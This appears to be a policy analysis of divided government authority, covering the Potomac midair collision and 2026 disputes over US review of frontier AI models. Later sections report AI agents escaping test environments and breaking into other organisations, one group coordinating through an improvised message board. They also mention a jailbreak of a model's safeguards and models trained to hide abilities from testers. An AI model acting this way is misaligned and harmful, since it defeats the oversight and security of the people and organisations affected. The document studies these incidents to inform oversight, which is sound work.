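*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (NTSB, 2026) describes a near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area in 2013. Tower controllers then formed a working group, which proposed moving the helicopter route east, over a motorway. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay "due to continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB could not obtain any document recording the proposal or the reply. If the recollection is right, a security veto may have kept the route in place, but outsiders cannot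 check who issued it or why.

The group later proposed marking three danger spots on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft would collide. The FAA's charting office rejected the proposal because "hotspots" referred to ground movement and did not belong on that kind of chart. The controllers had identified the danger, but only more senior FAA officials could approve changes to the route.

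The FAA also had radar data, but it had not used them to track close encounters before the accident. The data from January 2018 to February 2025 included 348 occasions when a helicopter on Route 1 or Route 4 and an aeroplane came within 500 feet of each other. One of the agency's automated systems produced 874 reports of possible risk around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls during that period. FAA rules required regional directors to review the helicopter routes every year, but the agency could not produce evidence that they had.

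The Army knew much less, partly because it did not take part in the main programme for sharing aviation safety data, ask the FAA for data or monitor flight data from its own helicopters. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, who could spend only half his time on flight safety. Tracking data later showed that helicopters had exceeded the height limit on 260 of 523 flights along the northern part of Route 4. The data covered all operators, but military flights made up about 79% of the helicopter tracks.

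The FAA had no process for telling helicopter operators when their aircraft had set off a collision alarm in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures after learning of such an alarm, so a notice from the FAA might have helped the Army too.

Pilots and controllers relied on each other. Several Army pilots thought that staying below the published height would keep them clear of landing aeroplanes, but the FAA had not designed the routes to guarantee that. Controllers often let helicopter crews avoid other aircraft by sight, and assumed that a crew who asked to do this had seen the right aeroplane. On the night of the accident, the helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported seeing the jet, but was probably looking at a different one.

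A similar problem affected a hotline between the airport tower and the Pentagon. It had not worked since March 2022 (Hernandez, 2025), but the FAA found out only after another near miss in May 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Controllers could still use ordinary landlines, which may be why nobody at the FAA noticed. The safety board did not list the broken hotline among the causes of the January collision.

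### How investigators divided the cause

The NTSB's statement of probable cause named the FAA first, for putting a helicopter route so close to a landing path, failing to review the routes regularly and failing to act on warnings. The other causes it listed included the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, and the tower team's workload and poor awareness of the traffic. The board also faulted the Army for not making sure that its pilots understood their altimeters' errors. It listed poor data sharing between the FAA, aircraft operators and other organisations as a contributing factor.

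The board addressed 33 of its 50 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army. These numbers do not measure fault, because the FAA also writes rules for airlines and other operators. But the board readily identified what each agency had done wrong. Responsibility was fragmented, in Braham and van Hees's sense, and several of the most serious failures concerned duties that were the FAA's alone, such as the annual route reviews, which the Army could not have carried out for it.

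### Single agencies also avoid blame

The FAA's response to the collision shows how a single agency can make it harder to establish what went wrong. Transportation Department rules required alcohol tests for the controllers involved, within two hours if possible. FAA managers took almost three and a half hours to decide that the controllers needed testing. They could still have ordered alcohol tests then, but they tested only for drugs, about 18 to 20 hours after the accident. Investigators found no sign that anyone had been drinking, but alcohol tests might have confirmed whether anyone had.

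Homendy also reported that the FAA repeatedly failed to give investigators information, even after agreeing to. On the night of the accident, a supervisor gave one controller responsibility for both helicopters and aeroplanes. In 2023, the tower had stopped requiring supervisors to record when and why they did this. That year, the regional approach control centre also asked for a lower limit on arrivals at the airport. Its manager said the request never reached senior officials because it was "too political". The FAA could have kept the records and passed the request upwards without another agency's agreement.

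A second agency can also warn of a danger. The NTSB had long urged the FAA to require equipment that receives other aircraft's position signals and warns the crew about nearby traffic. It did so again in an October 2023 letter about small passenger-carrying operators. In November 2024, about two months before the collision, the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. In a later simulation, the board found that such equipment could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The warning they received came about 20 seconds before impact and did not indicate where to look.

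GAO also recommended in 2021 that the FAA set up a way to exchange information with helicopter operators in the Washington area. The airport still had no formal process when the aircraft collided. GAO and the NTSB could publish warnings, but neither could order the FAA to act.

These examples support having a second agency look for errors, but they provide less evidence on whether it should share in the decision. The NTSB did not run the airspace, so it had no traffic to keep moving and no earlier decision of its own to defend. The Army had a role in the arrangement, but it raised no alarm because it had not collected the information it needed.

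### Which gap is most common?

The most common gap is that an agency has responsibility without enough power to act. CFIUS monitoring agencies can find a serious breach but cannot fine the company on their own. The Nuclear Weapons Council can approve a warhead programme but cannot fund it. The same gap can exist within a single agency, as it did when the tower controllers could see the danger on Route 4 but could not move the route.

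Mutual reliance appears in CFIUS's withdrawn filing, in its monitoring plans, and in the assumptions of pilots and controllers. Risks assigned to nobody are harder to find. The best examples are the mismatch between Route 4 and the Army's altimeters, and the lack of any process to tell helicopter operators about collision alarms.

These are a few cases that auditors, journalists or accident investigators had reason to examine, so they cannot show how common each gap is across government. In several of them, the agency that failed had both the job and the power to do it. The FAA could not show that it had reviewed its routes, the State Department took nearly nine months to answer a question about Tarapur, and Commerce reportedly would not act on Megaspeed. Critics who blame every such failure on shared authority understate the responsible agency's fault.

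## What happened when US agencies shared authority over frontier AI in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. No law specified which agency should review frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their time) or gave any agency clear power to stop one. Several offices then competed for the job. Much of what outsiders know about that contest comes from anonymous officials and lobbyists, some of whom presumably wanted one side to win.

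### Who wanted the job

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier AI models, was founded in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute and already had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Hadas Gold of CNN reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that much of the industry wanted CAISI to be the government's main contact for AI companies. But it had only about 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year, and nobody had to act on its findings.

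Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times as much money as CAISI. When OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents for their new models that summer, they listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. CAISI also lacked a settled leader. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer links partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

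The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has some of the government's best cyber specialists. Gold's unnamed sources said some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, adds that the NSA is not the obvious place to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It is less clear what the NSA's own leaders wanted.

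The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, which would have moved testing towards the intelligence agencies. Cairncross has only a few dozen staff in the White House. But his office reportedly led much of the drafting of the president's order on AI, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. The office could therefore influence who did the testing without doing any itself.

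Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved through the banks, calling together the heads of the largest ones on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. He reportedly pushed for faster action on the risks to the financial system. The Treasury had done little AI policy before, and it was unclear which of its offices could handle the technical work. Bessent had influence with the president but lacked an established testing team like the one at CAISI, which had little influence.

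### A deleted page and a cancelled signing

On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Within days the announcement had disappeared, and its web address showed an error message before later leading to CAISI's general website, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story published by ARY News.

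A source told Axios that CAISI's staff were not told why they had to take the page down (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*). Gold's sources later said that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an order the president planned to sign. They said it also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings between agencies. The page's disappearance was publicly visible, but the reports of the reasons and the ban on meetings come from anonymous sources.

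Transformer's sources said the testing continued after the page was deleted. Keeping CAISI out of the meetings would have done more harm than the deletion, because the officials designing a testing system would not have heard from the government's most experienced testers.

Officials also disagreed in public about what kind of review they wanted. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the president's former AI adviser, David Sacks, quickly played this down. Hassett then said that nobody wanted a "giant new bureaucracy". Uren quotes a Washington Post source who described a "knife fight" between Commerce and the national security aides.

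President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but canceled the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. He signed a revised version on June 2. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, the May draft let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before its developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30.

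Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought the two versions were otherwise much the same and that Sacks had only delayed the order. But the final version also added the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to the consultations. The draft had the other departments dealing directly with the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that contains CAISI. The change gave Commerce a more senior representative, but it also put one more official between CAISI and the departments in charge.

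The cancelled signing delayed the order by 12 days. If the reports are right, Sacks stopped the signing by persuading the president, which the agencies could also try to do. Sacks no longer held his White House post and was co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel that includes several technology executives. The delay did not result from a department's veto. It was not a deadlock either, because no rule or deadline yet required the agencies to decide.

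### What the June 2 order set up

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* put the Treasury, Defense (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through its cyber defence agency, CISA) in charge of reviewing frontier models. They had 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework with the developers. They had to consult the Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and Commerce. The order does not mention CAISI.

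A "covered frontier model" is one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other Defense officials, the Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA. Commerce is not among those consulted, although its staff had been testing models for two years.

Taking part is voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can let officials examine it for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners.

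Under the order, a single official decides whether a model is covered. The order does not specify who decides whether a covered model is safe enough to release, and it contains no procedure for settling a dispute among the three lead departments. If they can't agree about a model, the developer releases it by default. A security agency that wants to stop a release has no formal veto under the order and no way to appeal.

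The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model unusually good at designing pathogens would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. CISA, one of the three lead agencies, had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon's guide.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing of new models. But it leaves the departments' existing legal powers intact, including Commerce's power to control exports, which Commerce used against Anthropic ten days later.

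### Two restrictions in one month

Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5 to the public. Fable has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but stronger safeguards against misuse. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received Commerce's is-informed letter. The letter required a licence for access by any foreign national, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

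According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not give specific security reasons. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a general way to defeat them. Anthropic supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

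These objections are persuasive if the government was relying on the jailbreak that Anthropic saw, but less so if officials knew of a worse one and had not disclosed it. At the House hearing in July, Kessler, who runs Commerce's export controls, was asked whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the decision by raising concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had done so. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reported.

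When members of Congress asked whether his own bureau had analysed the risk, Kessler said that this was CAISI's job. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, but that its work had little influence. It attributed the decision to a struggle to influence the president among Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Both accounts could be right, since officials can cite a technical assessment that did not determine their decision. Neither account establishes whether CAISI recommended a ban. Kessler confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter without an interagency review.

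Commerce relaxed the restriction in stages. In late June it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, as Bove (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

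OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 at the same time. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites one unnamed source saying the Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked the company to begin with a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI confirmed that the government had made such a request. It started the limited release on June 26, sending customers' names to officials and receiving comments from them.

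The source said that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI agreed that the model was much better at cybersecurity tasks, but said it had not reached the company's own critical danger level. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI accepted the delay as a short-term step and said such a process should not become the "long-term default".

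CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the company could go ahead with the public launch, which followed on July 9 (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*).

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who restricted it | Commerce, in a binding letter | Two White House offices, reportedly, in a request |
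| When | After release | Before the public launch |
| Who could use it meanwhile | Nobody at first, then selected American organisations | Partners approved by the government |
| CAISI's part | Reportedly tested it days earlier, with little influence | Reportedly tested it before the public launch |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | 13 days |

OpenAI's request was legally voluntary, but the company had just watched Commerce shut down a competitor's best product. If OpenAI had cared only about the number of days without a public release, waiting 13 days would have made sense only if the chance of an 18-day ban was above 72%. But a recall would also have cut off existing customers overnight, while a limited release kept some, so a much smaller chance of a ban would have been enough to persuade the company to wait.

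When a congressman later asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The order allows release by default, but Commerce can reverse that default for any one company by sending a letter.

Lutnick's position made the process less predictable. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, he reportedly wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. If officials took that literally, each relevant agency had an informal veto that the order did not give it. The White House has never said which agencies count as relevant. An unnamed White House official denied that OpenAI had needed anyone's approval, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

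### Was the security claim a cover for leverage?

Critics objected to both restrictions. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, complained that it had no consistent rules. They warned that without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another.

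There was some reason to suspect that officials were singling out Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled it a supply-chain risk, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly refused a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic had also filed to go public, so a long shutdown could have been especially damaging. The government then lifted the controls after the company made promises about its future models, although these promises did not change how useful Fable was to hackers at the time.

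The letter's scope was also a poor match for the stated danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a foreign engineer who worked on its safeguards lost access. Commerce probably chose this restriction because export law gave it power over foreign access but not over dangerous users in general. Officials may still have been sincerely worried about jailbreaks.

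OpenAI's treatment is the best evidence that officials were not simply pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. They had not blacklisted OpenAI, but they also held back its comparable model, for almost as long. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles, two of the president's most powerful advisers, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. OpenAI got gentler terms, but Axios' source says the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic shutdown, so officials may have been rewarding cooperation rather than political loyalty.

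The government gained leverage and used it at least partly to obtain early testing. Testing is a security aim, so this bargain doesn't show that the original claim was a pretext. The charge of pretext would be much stronger with evidence that officials had demanded something unrelated to safety, such as the military terms Anthropic had refused.

### The agents that got out

In July OpenAI disclosed that a system of several AI agents had escaped from its test environment and hacked into another organisation. Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents. The companies tightened their testing procedures, and OpenAI planned to halt training for several weeks while it made changes.

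No agency visibly took charge. Gold reported in late August that the White House seemed to have little agreement about who was ultimately responsible for overseeing AI. The Cyber Director's office, Commerce, the Treasury and the Pentagon each had part of the work. Administration officials told CNN that sharing the work was the right approach for a technology that affects so many industries.

The June order had not given this task to anyone, though sharing the work may be sensible. The order dealt with the danger a finished model might pose in a hacker's hands, but these agents escaped while the companies were still testing them. It also told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, an instruction better suited to criminals than to a laboratory that loses control of its own experiment. Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's senior expert on AI security,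 wanted the government to set testing standards and treat frontier models as dangerous materials.

CAISI was an obvious candidate to work on such standards, but the administration had told it in June to stop publishing its assessments of models. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, a report by the financial news site Value the Markets, attributes that instruction to Cairncross. Transformer confirms the halt but not who ordered it. Keeping details of a dangerous capability secret can be reasonable, but a complete halt made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the government's testers had seen a problem and whether anyone had listened to them.

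In October a new presidential task force told AI companies to report incidents and rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That was about three months after OpenAI's disclosure.

### A framework that stayed private

The three lead departments had until August 1 to finish the voluntary framework. On August 3 an official said they had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The threshold and the tests behind it were classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

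The White House went through the framework with companies on August 4. Three unnamed sources said the White House would share the details only with participants (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It had not published the document by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). It left out open models, which users can download and run themselves. The sources said the framework did not clearly define "state of the art".

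Because the review leaves out open models, an American company could apparently release a powerful one without entering it. The exclusion makes some sense, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and a voluntary American scheme has little influence over Chinese developers. But the inability to recall an open model also makes testing before release more valuable for it than for a closed one.

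There is a good argument for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to hide the abilities officials were looking for. But publishing the procedure, including who decides, how long they have and how a company can object, would not help anyone cheat. Semafor reported a worry in the industry that firms left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

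Some critics of the secrecy wanted stricter rules and others wanted fewer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable safety rules, argued that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and thought the administration was heading for a more burdensome policy than its predecessor's. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan wanted civilians to lead oversight and was co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require this.

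Congress was also considering the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more funding, but a House budget rule prevented them from proposing it. The bill would also commission a study of whether to take CAISI out of NIST. According to two of Transformer's sources, some members had discussed moving it to Energy, Defense or State, because Commerce's duty to promote growth could conflict with safety. Critics of the export licensing system have the same complaint about Commerce.

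### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It contained four safety commitments and set no deadlines. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, was not among the six.

On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's new term for AI. It reports to the president and Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. Vance and Bessent are also members (Claire Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

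Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. None of them is from Commerce. In May Cairncross proposed a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence. That director now leads the whole effort, though the job is to coordinate policy rather than test models. Michael, one of Anthropic's main opponents in government, wrote the memorandum that the Pentagon used to justify blacklisting the company, and he now helps supervise its safety commitments.

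The task force includes civilian and security officials, but its announced job is to coordinate policy rather than decide whether a particular model can be released, so it is not fully a hybrid review body. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid progress in AI. Ashley Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force asked the president's science and technology council to assess three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models and accountability for them. Sacks was co-chairing that council when he reportedly helped to stop the May order.

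On December 3 the task force met with the six companies and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. By December 31 each company should form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of their boards review compliance by that date.

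These controls address the July escapes more directly than the June order did. The White House said they were meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. But the commitments are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

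Each AI company will hire its own auditor. If these companies can change auditors without anyone's approval, unlike companies under CFIUS agreements, their auditors will have an incentive to overlook problems.

### Weak compromise, pretext or nobody in charge?

Some evidence supports the charge that the scheme was a weak compromise. Its 30-day window falls between the 90 days in the May draft and the 14 that some companies wanted, and people who disagreed about compulsory review could accept a voluntary scheme. But nobody outside the government knows what length of review each department preferred, so 30 days could have been someone's first choice. According to Horizon's guide, Wiles reportedly pushed for a voluntary framework. If so, the scheme may be voluntary more because a powerful official wanted it that way than because agencies struck a bargain.

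The agencies argued in May but met their August deadline, and the government resolved both disputes over models within three weeks, so "deadlock" is a poor description of the year. Officials moved quickly when a decision was urgent, though in Anthropic's case they did so by leaving out most of the agencies.

The evidence that the Fable letter was a pretext is much weaker than the evidence in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, where a court could read the officials' file. The letter was poorly suited to its purpose and gave the government leverage, but a comparable restriction on OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about what these models could do.

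The record best supports the charge of diffused responsibility. Anonymous sources described a government clearance for the release of GPT-5.6, but the White House said there was no clearance to give. Kessler pointed to CAISI for the technical assessment of Fable, although CAISI reportedly had little influence on the decision. If GPT-5.6 had caused serious harm after its launch, the White House could have said that OpenAI alone chose to release it, and OpenAI could have replied that the government had tested it and raised no objection.

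This happened only partly because too many agencies shared a decision. Commerce sent the Anthropic letter alone, so it is clearly responsible for the legal act, even if it is unclear who influenced it. The larger problem with the releases is that the government officially denied having the power it used, so it never named an official to answer for using it. The private framework may name one, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

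## For which AI decisions would these problems matter most?

The government held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days and restricted Fable 5 for 18. Either would be quick for a decision on a chip licence but far too slow for a response to an AI agent that had escaped from its test environment. The table compares rough judgements of how long different AI decisions can wait with how long current procedures take.

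| Decision | How long it can wait | Time under present procedures | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping an escaped agent or a theft of model weights | Hours | No published joint procedure | The agent keeps running, or the thief keeps copying |
| Restricting a released model after someone finds a flaw | Days | A day for a letter from Commerce; 18 days to lift the one on Fable 5 | The model stays available |
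| Reviewing a model before release | Weeks | Up to 30 days | The developer releases it |
| Licensing a chip export | Months | 62 days on average for all licences in 2025 | The chips cannot leave |
| Reviewing a foreign investment | Months | 105 to 120 days, or longer if the companies refile | The deal closes |
| Setting standards | A year or more | Over 14 months without a replacement for one major rule | The old standard applies, or none does |

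The licence figure comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. The major rule is the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation of worldwide chip exports. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. It had issued no replacement by late July 2026, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

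Shared authority would probably do the most harm to decisions that must be made within days or weeks, because several agencies have a claim to them and a few lost days can change the result. Decisions about chip licences and investments can usually wait for a slow committee, though some companies lose sales. No committee can act fast enough for decisions that must be made within hours, and most of those belong to the company running the system.

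### Why a faster committee would not have stopped the escapes

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend. According to a comment quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, the agents went from one compromised machine to full administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Export rules allow five days for one appeal, which is more than nine times as long.

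But slow agencies did not cause the breach, because OpenAI could have stopped its own test at any time without anyone's agreement. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test could continue. An agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials 13 days later.

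Agencies cannot respond to an escape that nobody has detected, and Anthropic took even longer to notice its own incidents. Its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the company discovered this only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure.

Joint review would make matters worse if a company had to consult a committee before switching off its own agent. Stolen weights are harder to deal with, because the company may need the government's help to reach a server it doesn't control. If several agencies could provide that help, each might wait for another to act first.

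### Why the default matters more than speed

Suppose the agencies need 60 days to review a model, but the developer plans to release it after 30. If the review is voluntary, the developer releases the model on day 30, and the public is exposed to any danger that officials would have found in the second month. If the developer needs a licence to release the model, users wait an extra 30 days for a model that may be safe.

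A faster review helps in both situations if the agencies reach a decision. If they remain split, a 20-day deadline only brings the default outcome forward. The model is released on day 20 under the voluntary scheme, or stays blocked from then on under the licence rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security works with both defaults, so its delays can make some controls too strict and others too lenient. Licences to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, Transport Topics reported from industry data. Warren's letter cites reports that more than 100 companies flagged as security risks had not been added to the Entity List, so they could keep buying American goods that need no licence.

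The Bureau's 62-day average, which it describes as "significantly less than the 90-day statutory benchmark", covers only the applications it processed. It excludes undecided applications, however long the exporter has waited. This may help explain why a third of respondents to the CSIS survey reported waits of over 300 days, though only 31 companies gave substantive answers.

The legal default may also not hold in practice. Under the June order, developers need no permission to release a model, but a legal analysis on Mondaq warns that taking part could become nearly mandatory, because companies that stay out risk security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. A developer that expects Commerce to restrict its model after release may treat the agencies' silence as a refusal.

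### When is another week of review worth it?

A simple example shows how the costs compare. All the figures are invented.

One agency has reviewed a new model and wants to approve it, but there is still a 5% chance the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm. Holding back a safe one costs $20 million a day, because customers and security teams cannot use it. A second agency could review the model in a week. Its review would catch 40% of the dangerous models the first agency missed, but would also wrongly hold back 5% of safe models for a further 30 days.

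The extra review prevents $200 million of expected harm (5% × 40% × $10 billion). A week's delay costs $140 million if the model is safe, and the risk of a false alarm adds $30 million. Since there is a 95% chance that the model is safe, the expected cost is about $162 million. The expected benefit of the extra week therefore exceeds its expected cost by nearly $40 million.

A second week might catch only another 15% of the dangerous models. It would prevent $75 million of expected harm but cost about $133 million, so the agencies should stop after the first week.

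Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance that the release is dangerous. If a dangerous release would do $10 billion of harm, the first extra week of waiting is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 4%. If it would do $100 billion of harm, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. Nobody can measure the harm this precisely, so two agencies could read the same test results and disagree in good faith about whether to wait.

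Now suppose that the agencies finish the review, still put the chance that the model is dangerous at 5%, and cannot agree. If the default is release, the expected harm is $500 million. If the default is a block, the expected cost is $19 million a day, which reaches $500 million after about 26 days. A shorter block is therefore cheaper than release, but only if officials use the time to find out whether the model is dangerous. If they learn nothing and then release it, the country pays for the delay and still faces the same expected harm.

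If a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, blocking it for more than about five days causes greater expected losses than releasing it. A licence rule that suits a few exceptionally capable models could therefore cause large losses if it covered every model.

### When to act first

Waiting has a different effect once a model is in use, because any harm continues while the agencies talk. Suppose someone reports a flaw in a released model. If the flaw is serious, attackers will do $180 million of harm a day. If it is not, suspending the model costs $20 million a day.

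An official should suspend the model before consulting anyone if the flaw has more than a 10% chance of being serious. At a 30% chance, leaving the model available during a week of consultation would cost $378 million on average, while suspending it for the week would cost $98 million. At 5%, leaving it available would be cheaper.

The threshold is much lower for an escaped agent, because stopping a test costs little. If the stoppage costs $1 million a day and the possible harm is still $180 million, a one-in-180 chance of that harm is enough to justify a day's stoppage. On those figures, OpenAI's staff should have stopped the test on June 27 unless they were almost certain it was safe.

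Another agency's opinion is still valuable after the model has been suspended. In this example, an 18-day suspension of a safe model would cost $360 million, and an agency that exposed the mistake on day 5 would save $260 million of that. Officials can suspend a model on weak evidence because they can lift the suspension later, but they cannot undo a release of model weights, which anyone may already have copied.

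Even a reversible restriction can do damage that isn't included in a simple estimate of daily losses. When Commerce restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, security teams in allied countries lost access too. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that the European Union spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos, then lost it within days of Anthropic's offer. Allies who expect sudden cut-offs may be less willing to depend on American models for their defence.

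### How much time does a delay buy?

AI companies now release models so often that a long review may finish after the next model is out. Release dates listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, show gaps of 70, 42 and 12 days between Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and gaps of 56, 28 and 49 days between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The median gap is 45.5 days. A 30-day review would take up about two-thirds of that, and a 90-day licence procedure would take longer than any of these gaps.

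The leading model also changes often. Since February 2024, the median model to top Epoch's capabilities index has stayed there for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A company delayed by a month could therefore lose much of its time in the lead, which gives it a strong reason to lobby against review or avoid it.

A company's staff can work on the next model during a review, so the review does not necessarily slow its research by a month. Chatham House criticizes restrictions just before release because they do not, it argues, slow development at the frontier. However, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government's private framework would limit employees' access to a model during the review. That could slow a company that uses its newest model in its own research.

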